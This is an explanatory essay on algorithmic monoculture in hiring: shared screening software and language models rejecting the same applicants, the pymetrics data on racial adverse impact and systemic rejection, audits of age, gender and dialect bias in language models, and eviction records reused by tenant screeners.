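A rejected applicant can usually try another employer, but that helps less if the next employer screens applicants with the same software. When many decision makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, where planting a single crop exposes the whole harvest to one disease. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

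### Why a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that employers can be worse off when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own recruiters. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or the algorithm. Recruiters at the two firms make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

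Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to an employer. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely if recruiters produce it, and 0.46 times as likely if the algorithm does. This is the Mallows model, one of the standard ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan used. Recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

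| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each of the two firms hires better people by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. The average quality of their hires is then 2.236, slightly worse than the 2.241 they would get if the algorithm didn't exist. The best candidate goes without a job 12.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% when both firms rely on their recruiters.

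The loss arises because the firm that hires second would benefit from a fresh ranking. If both firms use the same algorithm and it underrates the best candidate, both firms underrate her. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two posts to fill. The committee can hire the top two people on its list, or hire one and rank the others afresh the next day. In many ranking models, the committee does better if it ranks them again.

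The loss is usually small (about 4% in one of their examples), and in some ranking models sharing an algorithm does no harm. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, both firms gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the largest possible loss in a similar market, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied markets where firms pursue the same candidates. They found that results can improve greatly if firms use the shared algorithm strategically instead of just following its recommendations.

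Welfare in this theory mostly means the quality of the people firms hire. Even if employers lose little on average, an applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates could lose a lot.

### When repeated rejection becomes a wrong

The most prominent objection to monoculture concerns the people it shuts out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) credit the objection to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors, including Deborah Hellman. Creel also worked on the pymetrics study.

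The argument starts with a hypothetical company whose hiring software marks down people who write dates in a certain format, because a few employees in its training data who did so performed badly. This arbitrary rule serves the company poorly and denies a qualified applicant a chance at a job. But the company hasn't necessarily wronged her, because it had no duty to her to choose its staff efficiently. Rejecting her because of her race would wrong her, whether or not the rule was efficient.

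If most employers in a field use the same hiring software, a quirk in that software can shut an applicant out of the whole field. Exclusion on that scale harms a person's life enough to need a justification. A rule that doesn't help employers has none, and a rule that does help them may still not justify so much harm. This objection doesn't depend on bias against a group, since a model could accept equal shares of every racial group and still reject the same individuals everywhere.

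Measures such as the impact ratio would miss this, because they compare groups. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed one that follows individuals:

ratio = share of people whom every employer rejects / (employer 1's rejection rate × employer 2's rejection rate × …)

If two employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, about 16% of applicants (0.4 × 0.4) will be rejected by both. If 24% are actually rejected by both, the ratio of actual to expected shared rejections is 1.5. If the employers use identical models, they reject the same 40% and the ratio is 2.5.

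In the same study, sharing training data reliably led models to fail the same people in three datasets. Building models on the same general-purpose model had mixed results, depending on how developers adapted it. Employers can therefore end up rejecting the same people without using the same vendor, though a shared component doesn't guarantee it.

### What pymetrics's data made visible

An employer's records don't show whether the people it rejects find work elsewhere, so testing these ideas requires data from many employers about the same applicants. Bommasani and colleagues obtained such data from pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Each applicant had a unique ID, so the researchers could follow each person across employers. Their agreement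 allowed pymetrics to remove confidential information but not to veto the findings.

Each model learned from a client's current staff. The researchers again counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations. The clients' models differed, but they all scored applicants on how they played 12 or 16 games, 12 of which were the same for every position. The company kept the results for 330 days. If someone applied to a second client within that time, that client's model scored the games they had already played.

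### How averaging hides adverse impact

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all applications and found no differences large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues did the same and got the same result. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

A pooled ratio can hide large disparities. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs.

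| | Black applicants accepted | White applicants accepted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 80% | 50% | 0.625 for white applicants |
| Job Y | 30% | 60% | 0.50 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs together | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for jobs in finance. The recommendations for each type of job fail the four-fifths rule, but the combined results appear perfectly balanced. The warehouse recommendations don't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

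Pooling can also create a disparity even when no employer treats the groups differently. Suppose one employer accepts 80% of applicants from each group and another accepts 20% from each. If three-quarters of white applicants apply to the first and three-quarters of Black applicants apply to the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 65% and 35%, an impact ratio of 0.54.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race.

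| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | Further recommendations at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
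| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

The last column shows how many more of the group's applications would have been recommended if those positions had accepted the group at the same rate as the most accepted group. The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants made up about a tenth of the positions tested but received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, more than a quarter of the total. Of all Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one of them.

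Only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so the pooled figures probably hid the problem mostly by diluting it, rather than by cancelling out opposite biases. Suppose a quarter of Black applications went to jobs with an impact ratio of 0.6, and the rest went to equally selective jobs with a ratio of 1. The pooled ratio would be 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.90, the same as the actual pooled ratio.

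Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some large gaps by chance. The researchers corrected for this with a method that should keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags. The correction lowers the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82.

Adverse impact by gender was rare, affecting women at 17 positions and men at one. When the researchers considered race and gender together, they found that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of the increase may come from the method, which compares each group's acceptance rate with the highest group's. Splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise that highest rate.

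These disparities appeared even though the games involve no names or résumés and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. An earlier study, which the company funded, had confirmed that seven of its models were trained under constraints meant to do this. One possible explanation is that a model can treat groups equally in a test sample but not among later applicants.

The exact percentages are uncertain because about 60% of applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted adverse impact, because they had to leave out positions where too few applicants reported their race and couldn't count affected applicants whose race they didn't know. But the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who report their race apply for different jobs or play differently from those who don't. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where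 the four-fifths rule is a useful yardstick but not a legal standard.

The company's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The researchers dispute pymetrics's decision to pool the jobs, not its arithmetic. Pooling also matters for other vendors, because New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to tell auditors to merge data from several employers.

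### Applicants whom every model rejected

To measure systemic rejection, which means that one person is turned down everywhere they apply, the researchers needed to know how often it would happen by chance. Suppose Ana applies to firms X, Y and Z. The observed rate counts her if all three reject her. The independence baseline replaces her with three random applicants, one at each firm, and calculates how often all three would fail. For a person who applies to k positions, this is:

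baseline = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Each r is the share of applicants rejected for that position. The researchers averaged the result over everyone who sent the same number of applications.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. As a rough comparison, if the decisions were independent and every position rejected 42% of its applicants, the rates would be 3% and 0.02%. At a 50% rejection rate, they would be 6% and 0.1%. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also below the observed rate at every number of applications, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

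The evidence is much stronger for four applications than for ten. The 10% represents about 3,600 of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, while the 4% represents only about 20 of the 522 who applied to ten. About 84% of applicants applied to just one pymetrics position, and the data don't cover how they fared with employers who used other methods.

Some repeated rejections were automatic, because 42 models in the study served positions at more than one company, and anyone who applied to two companies with the same model received the same score from both. Few applicants did this, so most of the excess repeated rejections must have come from different models that weighed the same game results in similar ways.

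Bommasani and colleagues then ran the same test on the fictitious applicants in Kline and colleagues' experiment, whose applications went to 108 companies that probably didn't share a vendor. The independence baseline fitted those results well. It predicted that 33.3% of applicants with four applications would hear from no one, and the actual figure was 28.9%. For those with ten applications, the figures were 6.4% and 3.2%. These differences could easily be due to chance, given how few applicants were in some of these groups. The researchers suggest that excess systemic rejection may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

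The contrast is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues had deliberately made their applicants equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weak. Each résumé was also slightly different, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés that shared a name and characteristics such as age group and club memberships as one applicant. Real applicants differ much more, and even employers who worked separately would probably reject some of the same ones.

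The researchers did not break down systemic rejection by race, so their results can't show whether Black applicants were more likely than white applicants to be rejected everywhere. The pooled rejection rates were 47.5% for Black applicants and 41.7% for white applicants. If people applied to four positions with these rates and the decisions were independent, 5.1% of Black applicants and 3.0% of white applicants would be rejected from all four. If all four positions used the same model, those figures would be 47.5% and 41.7%. Sharing one model would therefore widen the gap from about 2 percentage points to 6, but reduce the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate from 1.7 to 1.1. The real models were somewhere between these extremes.

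### How many applications it takes

A hiring model can score anyone whose game results are on file, even for a job they didn't apply for, which researchers usually can't observe. Bommasani and colleagues therefore asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, and obtained results for 939. No one was rejected by every model, and the least successful applicant received 52 recommendations.

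Nobody can apply for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They started with the models that had scored each person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with them. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew random sets of models from each person's list. Each person had to apply to 25 models before the share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

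People who find a job usually stop applying, so those who sent ten applications in the original comparison may include an unusually large share of people whom the models score badly. The simulation helps with this problem because the researchers chose the applicants at random and set the number of applications themselves. Systemic rejection was still more common in the simulation than the baseline predicted.

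A recommendation gives an applicant only a chance of a recruiter's attention, so 25 applications might not lead to a single interview. The data contain no final hiring decisions. They also end in 2022 and cover only game-based screening, so the figure of 25 may not apply to newer tools or to software that reads résumés.

### Whether the models were right to agree

An applicant whom ten models reject may be badly suited to all ten jobs. *Picking on the Same Person* acknowledges that universal rejection is sometimes justified, for example when someone who hasn't passed the bar exam applies to work as a lawyer. The pymetrics data don't show how often such rejections were justified, because the researchers had no independent measure of the applicants' ability or of how well the models predicted performance.

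The independence baseline can't settle it either, because it assumes that every applicant has the same chance of rejection. Suppose half of applicants are strong and have a 20% chance of rejection at each employer, and the other half are weak and have a 60% chance. The average rejection rate is 40%, so the baseline predicts that 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% of applicants will be rejected by all four employers they apply to. The true share is (0.2⁴ + 0.6⁴) / 2 ≈ 6.6%, even if the employers share no software and never influence one another. So systemic rejection can be two and a half times as common as the baseline predicts simply because employers can tell strong applicants from weak ones.

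Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found the same problem in research on language models. Earlier work had concluded that these models agree more often than their accuracy would explain. Jo and colleagues used the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When they accounted for differences in question difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. Hard questions are like weak applicants in that separate judges tend to agree on both.

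But allowing for difficulty can also hide a real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed nearly independent, because a question that all of them got wrong looked hard. Their similarity became visible only when the researchers added models from other companies. Similarly, if the only evidence comes from pymetrics, an applicant whom every pymetrics model underrates looks the same as a weak applicant. Researchers would need outside evidence to tell the two apart, such as how well rejected applicants perform in similar jobs elsewhere.

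Still, the models were probably wrong about some applicants, and employers who reuse game results repeat any error in them. Suppose a capable applicant has a one-in-five chance of playing badly enough to be rejected, perhaps because she is ill or keeps getting interrupted. If she played separately for each of four employers with the same model, the chance that all four reject her would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four use the results of one session, the chance is 20%. She also has to wait 330 days before she can play again to improve her results.

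The findings on adverse impact don't depend on this dispute in the same way, because a large enough disparity can justify an investigation before anyone has measured the applicants' ability.

### Whether a monoculture leaves more people without work

Hedden and Raghavan object that systemic rejection by an algorithm need not leave more people unemployed. If three people apply for two jobs, one will go without whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An employer whose favourite has taken another job will move down its list, so someone who ranked second everywhere may still get hired. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 theory of monoculture, but this later paper with Hedden is much less critical of monoculture.

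A serious objection to treating the pymetrics figures as a measure of unemployment is that the models could recommend any number of people, whereas employers had a limited number of jobs. More varied models might have given more applicants at least one recommendation without creating more jobs. The choice of models would still affect who was hired.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture makes a whole social group more likely to go without jobs. If every available algorithm ranked one group or another at the bottom, a shared algorithm would certainly exclude a group, while a mixture might leave some jobs for every group. If no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could not exclude a whole group, but several different ones might do so by accident.

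Neither case is much like that of pymetrics, whose models recommended about half of all Black applicants. A group can be seriously disadvantaged even when many of its members have jobs. If many employers use the same model and it slightly underrates the group, its members have worse chances at every one of those employers. If the employers use different models, the biases may partly cancel out.

The same people could also face rejection for longer. Hedden and Raghavan think this unlikely, because a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. The stored game results, however, could not reflect such changes until they expired. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long-term unemployment harms people's health and finances and can make employers less willing to interview them. Concentrating rejections on fewer people can therefore do more harm than spreading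 them across many, even if the total number of jobs stays the same.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the loss of information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired better people when each had its own noisy estimate of every candidate than when all shared one equally noisy estimate. They did best when they shared the average of all the separate estimates. A monoculture could therefore outperform a variety of algorithms, but only if someone first paid for the separate assessments. Averaging the scores of pymetrics's models would not have provided the same benefit, because every model would still have relied on the same session of games.

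Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared vendor does make bias easier to find. In the pymetrics study, for example, researchers were able to check 156 employers using one set of records. But the company had to agree to share its data, and the researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

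## Language models as a common screener

Employers who buy from different vendors can still get similar judgements, because many hiring products now rely on large language models. These general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn to produce text from huge collections of it. Some products use the same model, and competing models are trained on much of the same material. When researchers gave many models the same candidates, the models often rejected the same people. Much of this overlap reflected qualifications, but the models also shared a bias against older applicants.

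### Why different products can give similar judgements

A hiring product may be built on another company's language model. Pinpoint, which makes applicant-tracking software, says it uses only OpenAI's language models. BrightHire lists Anthropic as its supplier for summaries. HR Tech Feed's *HR Tech News from Cangrade, Curately* reports that Cangrade's screening assistant lets customers choose between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Anthropic as the default.

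Nobody has a complete record of which hiring products use which models. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites more than 250 commercial AI tools for personnel work. One system can combine a résumé reader, a ranking model and other parts from separate vendors, and the employer usually can't inspect them. Even *The Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI (TARAI) Index* (Simpson and Sloane, 2025), a database of over 100 recruiting products, had to rely on marketing material and interviews.

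Figures for business in general suggest that a few suppliers dominate. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that companies' 2025 annual reports named Microsoft as an AI vendor 98 times, Google 47 times, Amazon 42 times and OpenAI 38 times, though most reports that discussed AI named no vendor. Suppliers also resell one another's models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to trace who provides models to whom. It found, for example, that Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to its own customers, and that IBM rents them when a client's application needs a larger model.

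Models from rival developers can also resemble one another because they are trained in similar ways. In pre-training, a developer produces a base model by training it to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlap at both stages, including shared collections of web pages such as Common Crawl and similar post-training methods. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models from different families gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. One possible explanation is that models learn from text that other models wrote, but the paper offers it tentatively because developers keep the details of training secret.

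Different models' answers are more alike in meaning than in wording. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored this similarity on a scale where 1 means about as similar as repeated answers from a single model. The score was 0.905 for meaning but 0.341 on one measure of shared wording. Two screening products could therefore describe an applicant in different words and still reach the same conclusion.

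### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one dataset of 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

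Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared a basic architecture, which added about 7 and 8 percentage points respectively to the agreement rate in the larger collection. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. In the smaller collection, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74%. Employers who each choose the most accurate model may therefore end up with more similar errors than employers who choose without regard to accuracy.

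The comparison with random answers exaggerates how much the models have in common, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It accounted for most of the excess agreement in similar data from Jo and colleagues.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs themselves. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This figure may be too high as well, because when a human rating is wrong, every model that disagrees with it appears to make the same error.

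The researchers then simulated hiring. Each firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its own list. With 20 firms choosing at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. With 20 different models, about 20% got none. Using different models thus avoided most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but still excluded far more applicants than random choice would. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been poor candidates.

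In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so the choice of models could not change how many people found work. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms made the worst hires when they all used the same one. They did best with the latest model from each of several AI companies, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed their greater similarity. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

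An applicant who sent 30 applications instead of one was about seven times as likely to be hired if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. A shared model helps people who have time for only a few applications, because others gain less by sending many.

### Ten model families and the same candidates

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested whether models treat social groups differently, which Kim and colleagues did not. It covered ten model families from ten developers and compared the base and post-trained versions of each. It used data from American job advertisements and online career profiles to create 760 fictional hiring contests, ten in each of 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. In each contest, the model had to choose which of two candidates to interview for one vacancy.

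In one contest, Jacob Schultz, a senior project engineer who graduated in 1999, competes with Dawn Behrens, a chief engineer, for a management post with the City of Austin. The researchers made eight versions of one candidate in every contest, varying the race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman) suggested by the name and the age (under 35 or over 45) implied by the graduation year. The names came from Kline and colleagues' experiment with real employers. The candidate's job history, degree and skills stayed the same, as did the rival. Each model chose between each version and the rival 20 times, with each candidate listed first in half the trials, for a total of 121,600 choices.

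The table shows in percentage points how belonging to each group changed a candidate's chance of winning the interview. The researchers labelled the two age groups "under 40" and "over 40".

| Model and developer | Over 40, base version | Over 40, post-trained | Black, post-trained | Female, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 (Baidu) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Falcon H1 (TII) | −4 | −2 | 0 | +5 |
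| Gemma 3 (Google) | −1 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −6 | −13 | +3 | 0 |
| Granite 4 (IBM) | 0 | −10 | +1 | +4 |
| Ministral 3 (Mistral) | −2 | −6 | +1 | +2 |
| Moonlight (Moonshot AI) | 0 | −5 | +5 | +1 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 (Nvidia) | 0 | −5 | 0 | +10 |
| Olmo 3 (AllenAI) | −5 | −9 | 0 | +2 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | −3 | −1 | +1 | +2 |

The results for race and gender are contrary to the usual historical pattern of hiring discrimination. Of the ten post-trained models, five significantly favoured Black candidates and eight favoured women. None significantly disfavoured either group, but all ten disfavoured older candidates.

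Post-training was associated with a further drop of 3.6 points for older candidates, with drops in eight of the ten model families. The shifts for race and gender were smaller and less consistent. Almost all of the gain for Black candidates came from Gemma and Granite, whose base versions had disfavoured them by about 7 points.

### Agreement about qualifications and agreement in bias

Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival in more than half of the trials. The base models systemically rejected 5.6% of candidates, and the post-trained models 17.3%. The figure would have been about 1% if each model had chosen at random, and close to 50% if the models had been identical. This measure is narrower than rejection by every employer, because it compares each candidate with one rival for one vacancy.

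The researchers separated two kinds of similarity to find out what the models agreed about. They first averaged each candidate's success rate over all eight versions, which removed the effect of race, gender and age. The average correlation between models on this measure rose by 0.377 with post-training. They then looked only at how the success rate changed between versions of the same candidate. The correlation between the models' biases rose by 0.092.

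Most of the rise in systemic rejection therefore seems to come from models agreeing about who suits the job. Measures of how well a candidate matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3% in the base models, a change an employer would welcome. Race, gender and age explained about 1.6%. These results don't fully separate agreement about qualifications from shared bias, because the rival's name and graduation year stayed the same in all eight versions. If the models share a bias against older people, an older rival would lead them to agree for reasons unrelated to qualifications.

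Base models are also a weak standard of comparison. The base version of Granite barely responded to qualifications, so no sensible employer would use it for hiring. A comparison with human recruiters judging the same contests would better show what changes when employers adopt these models, but the study didn't include one.

Differences between the groups are stronger evidence of bias, since every group had the same qualifications and faced the same rivals. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, systemic rejection ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% with the post-trained ones. The post-trained models systemically rejected 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. The gap between the lowest and highest group rates was wider with the post-trained models (9.5 percentage points, up from 5.4), but the ratio between them was smaller (1.8,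 down from 2.9), so whether inequality grew depends on the measure.

AllenAI publishes versions of Olmo from different stages of post-training, so Bone and colleagues could check when the age bias grew. The penalty for older candidates rose from 5 to 10 points when developers trained the model on examples of good answers, and later stages hardly changed it. The model's use of candidates' qualifications also improved most during the training on example answers. These findings come from a single model.

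Post-training may bring out a bias that the model already learned in pre-training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested this idea with metaphors. After training on example answers that included one comparing time to a sandwich, a base model still most often compared time to a river. A single example could strengthen an existing tendency but could not create a new one, which took five to seven repetitions. Olmo and GLM fit this account, since their base versions already disfavoured older candidates. Granite's base version showed no age bias, but it hardly evaluated candidates, so any bias had little chance to appear.

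The results also depend on how an employer asks the question. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, post-training again lowered the scores of older candidates. Systemic rejection ranged from 47% to 55% across groups under the post-trained models, compared with less than 1% under the base models. The order of the groups by age is therefore more reliable than the 17.3% figure.

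### Why audits disagree about who benefits

Other audits of language models have found biases in different directions, partly because they tested different models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models real job postings and asked whether to call back an invented applicant. They used 24,024 pairs of applicants, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, about the same as the gap Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference.

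The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either measure. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and then came closer to neutrality. The evidence for a reversal is limited because only one model in the test came from before 2024.

Details in a prompt can expose a bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks added company names, descriptions of workplace culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates to the prompts. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, and simple instructions to avoid bias did not remove the gaps. The strict 10% limit may have widened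 them.

The wording of a job advertisement can have the opposite effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that advertisements stressing assertive qualities lowered women's scores, while language about cooperation partly reversed the effect. Coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white. The models reacted mainly to an explicit statement of the candidate's group, which an ordinary application wouldn't contain.

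Audits also test other decisions, such as pay. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of the difference came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical wording on 300 résumés, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates of three out of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but of only one acting as a senior personnel expert. An employer who found that a model selected enough women for interview would still need to check the salaries it suggested for them.

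A model's stated opinions are an even poorer guide to its choices. *BiasLab* (2026) tested whether ten models agreed with general statements about hiring older and younger workers. Nine leaned towards older workers, and all ten rejected the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring the young. In Bone and colleagues' contests, which gave a graduation year but never mentioned age, the bias favoured younger candidates.

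Some of the preferences that models appear to show come from the design of the test, such as the order of candidates or the answers on offer. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used 620 résumés and nine models to separate these effects from real signals of a person's background. It found that models could still recognise applicants' backgrounds without the details that employers usually redact.

### Names and dialect

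A model that treats Black names favourably may still penalise the way some Black applicants write. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues compared how language models judged people who expressed the same ideas in standard American English and in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The models associated the dialect with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that newer models at the time described African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned race, but still judged the dialect harshly.

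The problem persists in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5. On average, Black names raised the share of answers rating a person as hireable by 3 percentage points, while writing the same self-introduction in African American English lowered it by about 30 points. Every model showed both patterns, although five of the dialect gaps were not statistically significant on their own.

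Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily find, since swapping names is easier than rewriting a text in another dialect. An audit that changed only names would make these models look fair or even biased in favour of marginalised groups. The dialect test used only 15 invented introductions, and many people who speak the dialect would probably not use it in a formal application. The bias could matter more for chat messages or transcripts of recorded interviews.

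Ranking applicants against one another may make the bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, with the same meaning but in different dialects, on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings between dialects grew when the models saw both tweets together, though this did not hold consistently for other versions of Llama, one of the models. A company that tests its software on one application at a time could miss a disparity that appears when the software compares candidates.

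The shared penalty may begin with the training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training, often rate text in the dialect lower. Developers who use similar data and reward models could all pass on the same prejudice without copying one another.

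*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) found that AI screeners broadly agreed on which AI models wrote the best applications, regardless of the candidates' quality. Applications written by models that people run on their own equipment did worse. Screeners also favoured text written by the same model as themselves. An applicant's choice of writing tool could therefore affect the result at many employers.

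### Missing evidence from real hiring

These studies show how models behave in tests, but employers' products may behave differently. Bone and colleagues used short invented profiles instead of full résumés. They also needed models that had public base versions and fitted on a single chip, so they tested only medium-sized open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Many commercial products use larger models that outsiders can access only through the developer. Vendors also add their own instructions, résumé-reading software and cut-offs, any of which could reduce or increase a bias. Recruiters make the final choice, but participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly followed biased advice.

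Researchers have paid little attention to some marginalised groups. Most of the large audits vary race and gender, and few vary age. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed awards related to disability, but none of the large comparisons described here tested whether many models share that bias. Those comparisons also did not vary migration status or class directly, though a name can hint at both.

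There are no data for language models like the pymetrics records that Bommasani and colleagues analysed. Researchers would need records from several vendors that they could link by applicant, along with information about age, race and disability that many applicants never provide.

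## How one institution's record becomes the next one's input

Employers, landlords and insurers that use different vendors and models can still turn down the same person because they read many of the same records. A hospital sends an unpaid bill to a debt collector, a landlord files for eviction, or a tax official marks a family as a fraud risk. Institutions that had no part in the original dispute then use the resulting record in their own decisions. *Getting to Home* (Greene et al.) reports that more than 100 million US residents have negative records such as evictions, criminal records and debts in collection.

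When an institution reuses another's records, it copies the mistakes along with the facts. Eviction Lab's *The Scarlet E* describes Randy Dillard Jr., whom tenant-screening companies confused with his father because they matched eviction records by name. Landlords refused to rent to the son as well, and he had to move in with relatives. Even if the landlords had used different software, or none, they could all still have rejected him, because every report they bought contained the same mistake.

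### Eviction filings

*The “Scarlet E”* (Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues, 2025) reports that American landlords file about 3.6 million eviction cases a year. In most places a filing becomes public immediately and stays public even if the judge dismisses the case or rules for the tenant. Tenant-screening companies collect these filings and typically report them whatever the outcome. Black renters make up less than a fifth of renters but face more than half of filings, so landlords file against them at over four times the rate for everyone else.

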